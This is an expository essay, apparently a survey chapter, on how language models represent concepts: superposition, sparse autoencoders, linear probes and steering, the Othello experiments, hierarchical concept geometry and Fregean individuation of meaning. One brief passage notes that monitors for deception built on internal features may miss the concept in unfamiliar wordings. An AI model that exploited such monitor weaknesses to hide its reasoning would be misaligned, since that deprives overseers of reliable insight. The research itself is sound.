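# How concepts are represented in language models and whether they individuate meaning

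## What it means for a representation to pick out a concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Inside the network, the text exists only as long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers correlate with things people have words for, such as weekdays, royalty or the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers call such a pattern a representation of the concept. Finding these patterns is one of the main tasks of interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

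In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers discussed how a network could represent a concept as a pattern spread across many units, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). By 2024, researchers were extracting millions of such patterns from commercial models. It is less clear what a given pattern represents. One that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge might represent that bridge, the landmarks of San Francisco, bridges that tourists photograph, or a mix of things grouped together only by the tool that found the pattern.

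### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers), in a table with one row per token type. The table has 50,257 rows in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 2B, according to Liu and Han's *ICA Lens* (2026).

A word's embedding is the same in every context, so "bank" starts from the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank". *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that in older systems, where this vector never changes, one mathematical model of how text arises makes it roughly an average of hypothetical vectors for the word's separate senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "bank" had its financial sense nine times in ten, its vector would lie close to the vector for that sense, shifted slightly towards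 the one for the river sense.

Context enters in the layers, of which GPT-2 Small has 12 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector h. Each adds its output to it:

h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

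next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the running total of a token's embedding and everything that attention and the MLPs have added to it so far, leaving aside some rescaling. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is in the hundreds or thousands, and the "geometry" of concepts is how these points are arranged.

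The usual yardstick for comparing two activations is cosine similarity, which looks at where the vectors point and ignores how long they are:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

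*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the activations of words such as "bank" and "mouse" in pairs of sentences that call for different meanings. In all three models tested, a word's two activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones, even though the next-token predictions differed most at the end. When the researchers moved a late activation from one sentence into the other, the predictions shifted toward those of the first sentence. Two activations can therefore have high cosine similarity and still lead to different outputs. The measure can also mislead because activations often lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated tokens score high. Some of the test sentences are weaker evidence about meaning. In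 "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes too late to affect the activation of "bank" in a model that reads from left to right.

### Directions, probes and steering

The simplest way for one activation to represent several concepts is to add their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The cosine similarity of the two parts is about 0.17, so they point in fairly unrelated directions. In this literature, a direction is a line through activation space along which researchers take some property to increase.

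One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation vector h. The researcher chooses the property, labels examples of it, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive when the property is present. This probe is linear, so w is a direction.

A probe's success depends on how the researcher divides the property into categories. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted the stones into black and white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes that sorted the same stones into "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. A researcher who had tested only the colours might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

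Steering works the other way, from the activation to the output. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and the model continues from there. If v stands for a concept, a larger α should bring more of that concept into the text, as when steering made Anthropic's model Claude talk only about the Golden Gate Bridge. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that visible effects require strengths the model would not usually reach, and that steering often produces nonsense. He still counts the cases where it works as evidence that the direction plays a causal role.

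The units that such methods find are called features, but definitions of the word vary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect it. This definition assumes a link to a concept, which is awkward when that link is in doubt. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a numerical value that a network computes, from a concept, which is a qualitative characteristic that a text may or may not have. Under these definitions, a method can produce a feature and people can label it without establishing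 which concept, if any, it corresponds to.

### Superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. Most neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers cannot match each concept to a single neuron, as they had hoped. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this happens because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions of those features cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap and interfere with each other.

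Three features in a plane are enough to show the effect. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses rock, paper and scissors, with the directions (½, √3/2), (½, −√3/2) and (−1, 0). Each direction has length 1 and any two are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The readout for a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

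| Active features | Activation | Rock reads | Paper reads | Scissors reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rock and paper | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is harmless because a ReLU, the common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes both −0.5s. With two active, each reads at only half its true strength and the inactive third reads −1. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were active. No decoder can tell all three active from none active, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

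Storing more features than there are dimensions helps only if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Features interfere less in larger spaces, because a space with many dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles.

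Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Directions can also overlap for more than one reason, as two examples from Ivanov and colleagues show. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" could share dimensions merely because they almost never appear in the same text, which would make the overlap a by-product of packing. The days of the week may share a subspace because the model uses their order, in which case the overlap carries information about the concepts. The angle between two directions is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

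### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers use to undo superposition. They train it on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. For each activation h it computes:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn the d numbers of h into a much longer list z, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry should be zero. The decoder matrix D then builds ĥ, the reconstruction of h. It multiplies each of its columns by the matching entry of z, adds up the results and adds a constant c. Each column is a direction in the model's activation space, each entry of z says how strongly one feature is active, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make the following loss small on average:

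L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, a network so wide could copy its input. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so it is of little use in training. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the loss by halving every entry of z and doubling every column, which would leave just as many features active. One common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

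In the last step, a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label describing what they share. Using an early dictionary of 4,096 features, Grindrod finds only four that are noticeably active on the token "growing" in a sentence from the opening chapter of *Moby-Dick*. Their labels cover forms of the word "grow", endings in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. He chose this example because it is clean. Most tokens activate more features, some of them hard to interpret.

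The loss has no term for meaning, and the triangle shows that the sparsest code can differ from one that matches the model's concepts. Suppose rock and paper often occur together. A dictionary with three columns codes their joint activation, (1, 0), with two entries of 1 and a penalty of 2λ. A fourth column along (1, 0) reconstructs the same activation perfectly with a single entry and a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours a "rock and paper" feature, whether or not the model treats that combination as a single concept.

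### Words, senses and concepts

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) sorts the main positions into three groups, which treat concepts as abstract and independent of any mind (Gottlob Frege), as determined by things outside the head (Hilary Putnam), and as structures of information inside the mind. For studying models, it is enough to say that a concept is what a thinker or system uses to sort, infer and speak about something as one kind or one thing. Barez and colleagues similarly define it as a "distinct, reusable unit of information". They add that it need not have a human name, so a network could have concepts that people have no words for.

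Words are a poor guide to concepts. "Bank" is one word for at least two concepts, while "sofa" and "couch" are plausibly two words for one. Frege's best-known example is evidence against identifying concepts by reference, the relation that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes as the use of words for objects, events or people in the world. The early Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, before they knew that both were the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is uninformative, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports a discovery, which *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) describes as "two routes, one object". If a name contributed only its reference, the two sentences would have the same content.

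Frege concluded in 1892 that a name has a sense as well as a referent, and he called the sense "the mode of presentation" of the referent. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that he used this distinction to account for how a statement of the form "a = b" can be informative.

To individuate a concept is to say when two representations count as the same concept and when they count as different ones. Hesperus and Phosphorus are one concept if we individuate by reference, since both names refer to Venus, but two if we individuate by sense, since a person can believe that Hesperus is visible tonight and doubt that Phosphorus is. The same issue arises in the Othello network, where a single stone can be both "black" and "mine", and the two ways of picking it out gave very different results. Whether a feature represents a given concept therefore has no definite answer until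 we specify how finely to distinguish concepts.

### Four tests

Researchers rarely state a standard for individuation, but four requirements recur in their arguments.

1. The representation stays the same across wordings. A representation of financial institutions should turn up for "bank", for "lender" and for the French "banque". *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) treats paraphrases and translations as possible changes of sense that leave the reference alone. Stability across them is therefore better evidence for a shared reference than for a shared sense.

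2. It stays distinct from related concepts. A detector for nurses that responds equally to women has picked out something else. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) turns this into a measurement. It takes a subspace, meaning a set of directions together, and asks how far it holds all the information about one concept and how far it is free of information about others.

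3. It does not depend on the method that found it. The experiments in the same framework, on gender and profession in Google's language model BERT, indicate that the subspace for a concept may not be unique. SAEs can likewise end up with different dictionaries when only the random starting point of training differs. Barez and colleagues make the point about refusal: a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure involved, or the whole of it.

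4. The model uses it as that concept would be used. A representation of Wednesday should lead to "Thursday" when the text asks for the following day. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents a property only if it uses the information in its activations to perform the task at hand, a condition that *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares with its own.

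The last requirement is needed because carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. *Use and usability* (2026) considers a person who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state depends on the scene as closely as it would without the glasses, so we cannot describe this as misrepresentation in terms of information alone. Similarly, a successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from a model's activations, but not whether the model ever recovers it.

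Shi and colleagues grade evidence for features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, an activation carries some statistical information about the feature. At higher levels, researchers recover the feature's direction, show that intervening on it changes behaviour as expected, and finally predict the results of experiments they did not use to fit their account. The scale is closely relevant to the tests of method and use, but it presupposes that someone has already fixed which property the feature stands for. The tests of wording and of related concepts check which property that is.

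Engineers who monitor a model for deception, or steer it away from a dangerous subject, treat a representation as if it stood for that concept and nothing else. If the representation fails one of the tests, the monitor may miss the concept in an unfamiliar wording, or the steering may have unintended effects.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing in a model could pick out a concept. The most common view is that a concept is a direction in activation space, and that an activation contains more of the concept the further it lies along that direction. Others hold that many concepts are curved shapes (manifolds) or regions, which no single direction can capture. Holists such as Grindrod think meaning lies in how close a great many representations are to one another. Sceptics about feature dictionaries say that no set of features is privileged, so any list of a model's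 concepts depends on the method used to produce it. Others argue that no geometric property determines what an internal state is about, and that its content must come from something else, such as its causes, history or use.

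## The view that each concept is a direction

If each concept is a direction, the activation for a text about a French queen lies far along the "royal", "female" and "French" directions at once. The view appeals to researchers largely because they can then measure how strongly a concept is represented with one dot product and change that strength with one vector addition.

### From word analogies to features

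In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in a network trained to predict text, the differences between certain pairs of word vectors were almost the same:

king − queen ≈ man − woman

Adding one fixed "male to female" vector to "king" gives roughly "queen", and adding it to "man" gives roughly "woman". If the same vector works for all such pairs, it is natural to treat it as the network's representation of the contrast between male and female.

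Analogy tests check how general this is. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the tester computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. With the GloVe word vectors from 2014, this method solved 75 percent of one set of analogies. Lee and colleagues report that, with the same vectors, it solved fewer than 30 percent of a larger set that Anna Gladkova and colleagues built in 2016. The famous examples were therefore an unusually favourable sample.

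The claim became a general hypothesis about neural networks in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed in their work on superposition that networks represent features of the input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025. Researchers can use SAEs to find such directions without choosing the concepts in advance. Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied them to a small model in 2023, and Adly Templeton and colleagues used them to extract millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

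The best known of these is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the evidence for its label. The feature was active on descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, although similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

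Other features were more abstract, such as one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. These results are good evidence that many useful directions exist, but weaker evidence that models represent concepts only as directions, because an SAE rebuilds activations as sums of directions however the model is actually organised.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar view of human concepts, known as atomism. On his account, a simple concept such as DOG has no definition or parts. It gets its meaning from a lawlike connection to dogs, so a thinker could in principle have DOG without having ANIMAL or BARK. A dictionary of features looks like a list of such atoms, because each feature has its own direction and features combine by addition. But Fodor's theory is about what gives a concept its meaning, while the linear representation hypothesis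 is about how a network stores it. Someone could accept that a model has a "dog" direction and still hold that it stands for dogs only because of its connections to "animal" and "bark".

### How much the hypothesis claims

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is easy to test and already has counterexamples, such as the way some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

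Counterexamples cannot refute the weak form, by contrast, because a defender can reply that any feature found not to be linear was not one of the "some". Finding that one feature is linear is also little evidence about others, even ones that share a name. For example, one study of gender looked at whether "king" could be turned into "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about a nurse, so the first result does not support the second. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, each with its own standard for when two representations count as one.

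Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave this view a more exact, causal form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a feature of the output that can change while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for the concept male⇒female, because they are supposed to differ only in gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, since a word cannot change to both French and Russian at once.

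With these definitions, Park and colleagues separated three claims that researchers had often run together:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the words in all of a concept's pairs point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's value from the model's representation of the text.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to that representation changes the concept's value and leaves separable concepts alone.

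The subspace claim leads to the measurement claim in a few steps. At the end of the network, the model has one vector λ for the text so far and one output vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. It gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If every male–female pair differs along the same direction, that direction gives the log-odds for each pair, up to a positive factor that may vary between pairs. The direction is then a linear probe for gender. It is cleaner than a trained probe, which could mix French into its gender direction if the French texts in its training examples were mostly about men.

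### Reading directions and steering vectors

The direction used to read a concept generally differs from the one used to change that concept alone. Suppose that the reading direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both the gender and French scores by 1. Adding the steering vector (1, −1) changes only the gender score, because its dot product is 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the French one.

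Now replace every output vector (p, q) with (p − q, q) and every text vector (a, b) with (a, a + b). All the dot products stay the same, since a(p − q) + (a + b)q = ap + bq, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. The angles, however, change:

| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Reading direction for gender | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Reading direction for French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
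| Clean steering vector for gender | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of the reading directions | 0.71 | 0 |

Training depends only on the predictions, so it cannot favour one set of coordinates over the other. A cosine similarity of 0.71 between two concepts may therefore result only from the choice of coordinates. In the new coordinates, the two concepts are at right angles, and the same vector can be used both to read gender and to steer it.

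Park and colleagues generalised this with what they call a causal inner product, which measures angles so that all causally separable concepts are at right angles to each other. They proved that such a product turns each reading direction into the matching steering vector if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. This unites the three claims: word pairs give a direction, the direction is a probe, and the inner product converts it into an intervention.

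To estimate the product, they assumed that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French tells us nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) describes how the output vectors vary across the whole vocabulary. The assumption does not single out this formula. It leaves one free number per dimension, and the researchers set them all to 1 without a principled reason.

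This result makes concepts less independent of one another than the slogan "each concept is a direction" suggests. The steering vector for gender depends on which other concepts count as separable from it, and the angles between directions depend on every word in the vocabulary.

Park and colleagues tested this view on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. For each concept, they estimated a direction from all but one of its word pairs and checked whether the remaining pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French⇒Spanish direction, which they estimated from single words, also separated French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not. As they added more of the gender vector to the representation of "Long live the", "queen"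 became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. Adding the gender vector did not make the capitalised "King" more likely relative to "king".

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out two limits of counterfactual pairs. No pair of words differs only in truthfulness, and a single pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their rank in a pack of cards and their moves in chess. Averaging over many pairs removes much of this ambiguity, but the researcher still decides which pairs belong together, and therefore which concept is being tested.

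### Hierarchies of concepts

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so it does not fit the method of pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) extended the account by giving each feature a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. All words for animals should then have the same projection on the "animal" vector. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is represented by a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value.

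In this account, hierarchical relations between concepts correspond to right angles between vectors. Going from "animal" to "mammal" makes the concept more specific without making it any more or less animal, so the "mammal" vector should be the "animal" vector plus a step orthogonal to it. If "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), the step is (0, 1), and its dot product with "animal" is 0. Choe and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They found the predicted right angles in Google's Gemma, and concepts close together in WordNet tended to have vectors with higher cosine similarity.

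*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the importance of those right angles. Its experiments applied the same code to emotions, to categories filled with random objects, and to output vectors from an untrained model. All three produced near-right angles. Words for joy had a projection of about zero on sadness, although they should have pointed away from it.

The reason is partly mathematical. Using the causal inner product amounts to first "whitening" the output vectors, which pushes them towards right angles with one another. Suppose that a vocabulary has six words, a to f, and that whitening has made their vectors exactly orthogonal and of length 1. Invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" containing only a. With each concept represented by the average of its words,

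blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

and the dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The made-up hierarchy passes the test perfectly. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. But random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway: in the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model, their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by only about 0.02.

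This is a serious objection to treating right angles as evidence that a model has a concept. It does not affect the finding that word pairs share a direction, because random pairs did not line up this way. The departures from right angles are also more informative than the right angles. In Park and colleagues' data, the verb concepts overlapped with each other, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs but not with French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

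Later work keeps the hierarchy but does not require exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the hierarchy from how often words appear near each other. In older word vectors, the directions of greatest variation separate broad branches of WordNet, and directions with less variation separate finer ones. Large language models show the same pattern. On this account, a model can place "mammal" correctly among the animals without giving it its own direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to names of several tokens by learning a linear map from, for example, "Babe Ruth" at an earlier layer to "baseball player" at a later one.

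### The Othello board

The clearest test of the direction view is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer network on millions of games made of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01 percent of the time. A version trained with a quarter of the possible games removed did almost as well on games it had not seen, so it was not simply recalling memorised games.

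Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time and did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Adding a nonlinear layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7 percent. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They sorted the discs into those of the player about to move ("mine") and those of the opponent ("yours").

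| Probe | Accuracy at the first point tested | Accuracy at the fourth | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state for a given square and move is right 61.8 percent of the time, and the linear probe for colours starts out barely more accurate than that.

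Simple algebra explains the gap. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. A linear probe for black that had only these two quantities would need weights u and v and an offset b such that:

- u + v + b > 0 and −u − v + b > 0 for the two black cases;
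- u − v + b < 0 and −u + v + b < 0 for the two white cases.

Adding the first pair gives b > 0 and adding the second gives b < 0, so no linear probe can satisfy both pairs. A nonlinear probe can compute the colour as the product m × t. The two sets of results are compatible because the nonlinear probe was computing the colour from quantities that the network represented linearly.

Steering confirmed that the network uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues altered one square in each of 1,000 positions and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without steering, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc cut this to 0.10, and adding an "empty" direction to erase one cut it to 0.02. Some attention heads also attended only to moves by one side.

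From about the middle of the game, however, the network's predictions of legal moves often settled at an earlier layer than the one at which probes could recover the full board. When few squares are empty, the network may have a shortcut for finding legal moves without first working out the full board.

Researchers individuating a model's concepts cannot assume that it uses their categories. A spectator would naturally divide the discs into black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a study with almost identical results, notes, however, that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. On any single move, both divisions sort the discs into the same groups. They differ only across moves, because the player to move changes, so a researcher who looked only at one player's moves could not tell them apart.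 This can happen even with 64 squares and known rules, so it can easily happen with concepts such as deception or royalty, for which nobody has a complete list of alternatives to test.

In *Actually Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, Nanda argued that the episode shows the hypothesis has predictive power, because the model turned out to have a linear representation even though the first study had looked like evidence against one. But someone who believes the hypothesis can respond to every failed probe by looking for better labels, and if none turn up, can say that nobody has found them yet. In Othello, the steering experiments provided a separate check that the new labels were right. Without such a check, believers could defend the hypothesis against almost any result.

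### Making the hypothesis testable

Theory and experiment also concentrate on different parts of the network. Park and colleagues' theorems apply only to the final vector, which the model turns into word probabilities, and the researchers state that they do not address earlier layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) has the same limitation. As Lee and colleagues explain, it traces linear structure to training models to predict the next token. Yet experiments usually find the strongest linear structure in the middle layers. One study of traits such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has a settled explanation for this, and the theorems cannot justify the many studies that look for directions in middle layers.

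Reading and steering are linked in a simple way at any layer. If the readout is h·v, then adding αv to the activation h raises the readout by α‖v‖². This is true of any vector v, even one that the rest of the network ignores, so a change in the readout does not imply that the model's behaviour will change.

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with specific ones. A claim must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. It must also say which of two things it asserts:

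1. **Formation:** some linear map from the activation predicts the feature on those data, with an average error below a stated tolerance.
2. **Use:** a specified change to that representation produces the corresponding change in the output.

For the Othello network, a claim about formation might be that a linear probe partway through the network identifies "mine", "yours" and "empty" on held-out games with less than 2 percent error. This claim is true, but it would be false if we replaced "mine" and "yours" with the colours of the pieces.

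The repair makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but it replaces one general claim about neural networks with many local ones, and it does not explain why some features are linear and others are not. Lee and colleagues cite a partial answer, which is that relations between things that often appear together in training data, such as countries and their capitals, tend to be linear, while relations between things that appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives, do not. The repair also takes the feature as given. If two concepts apply to exactly the same examples in the chosen data, a probe for one is also a probe for the other, so the definition of formation cannot distinguish them.

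Defenders have stronger replies than more examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, models that make the same predictions either all have a given linear property or all lack it. The two-dimensional example above fits this pattern, since changing the coordinates altered the angles but kept straight lines straight. Linearity may therefore be more stable than any particular angle.

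Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer an explanation of what a direction measures. They suppose that hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on generate the text, and prove that a model's representation f of a text x is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

Here A is a fixed matrix, b is a constant vector, and p(z₁ | x) lists the probability of each value of the first concept, given the text. On this account, an activation far along the "royal" direction means the text is almost certainly about royalty, not that it is about something very royal.

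The proof assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, which is often untrue early in a sentence. It also starts from a fixed set of concepts that humans can interpret, so it can explain why such concepts would be linear, but not which concepts a model has. Liu and colleagues themselves say that the link between SAE features and human concepts still lacks a theory.

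Other defenders concede that some features are curved and ask how much of a model these features account for. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) roughly split an activation into linear and curved parts by comparing it with the directions in which it could move. When a linear feature grows stronger, the activation moves along the direction in which it already points. When a feature represented on a circle around the origin changes, the activation moves at right angles to the direction in which it points.

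They then measured which part was more useful for identifying words the model was likely to produce later. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B, using only the linear part improved the result on five of six sets of tasks and made no difference on the sixth, which involved poetry. The other two models differed on arithmetic tasks, where the curved part alone did better than the whole activation in OLMo-2 7B and either part alone did worse in LLaMA-3.2 3B. This supports a qualified version of the direction view, in which directions carry most but not all of the readable content. The measuring tool was linear and could detect only what single words express, so it may have favoured linear features.

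### Features as a form of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use the direction view to argue that when a model forms a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, it has a basic form of conceptual understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. The text a model processes refers to the bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and as an orange bridge in California, and does so in many languages. To predict what comes next, the model has to treat these as references to one thing, which it does through a feature that responds to all of them. Beckmann and Queloz rank this as the lowest of three levels of understanding, below tracking facts about the world and grasping the principles that connect those facts.

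They consider the objection that any system that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with what the text is about, and that correlation does not make a variable a representation of the bridge. They answer that the feature also plays a causal role. Steering the feature changes what Claude writes about the bridge, and the model relies on it to answer correctly. They add that it must be possible to misapply a concept. If training has given a state the function of representing the bridge, its activation for something else counts as an error, as when Claude described itself as the bridge.

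The argument makes a good case that the feature functions in some ways as a concept, but it is less decisive about which concept. The feature also responds weakly to other bridges and landmarks, and those responses could be small errors, a sign of mere similarity, or part of what the feature represents. Steering the feature so far beyond its normal range cannot show which of these explanations is right.

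Beckmann and Queloz's answer to the objection is also hard to reconcile with atomism. It draws on functional role semantics, the theory that a state gets its meaning from what it does in the system as a whole, and Fodor spent much of his career arguing against such theories. On their account, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is like a concept because of what activates it and what the model does with it. A curved shape or a region of activation space would qualify just as well if it played the same role.

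## The view that a concept is a curved shape or a region

A direction suits a property that a text can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as being about royalty, but it suits the days of the week poorly. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the furthest apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. On a circle, each day is next to the days before and after it. Many researchers now think that models represent many concepts on curved manifolds like this circle, while others look for one or more regions of activation space for each concept.

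### Where the curves come from

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B sets of sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 for each sentence and plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most.

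| What varied | Number of sentences | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
| Temperature | 150 | Line |
| Colour | about 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Place, by latitude and longitude | about 4,000 | Branching tree |

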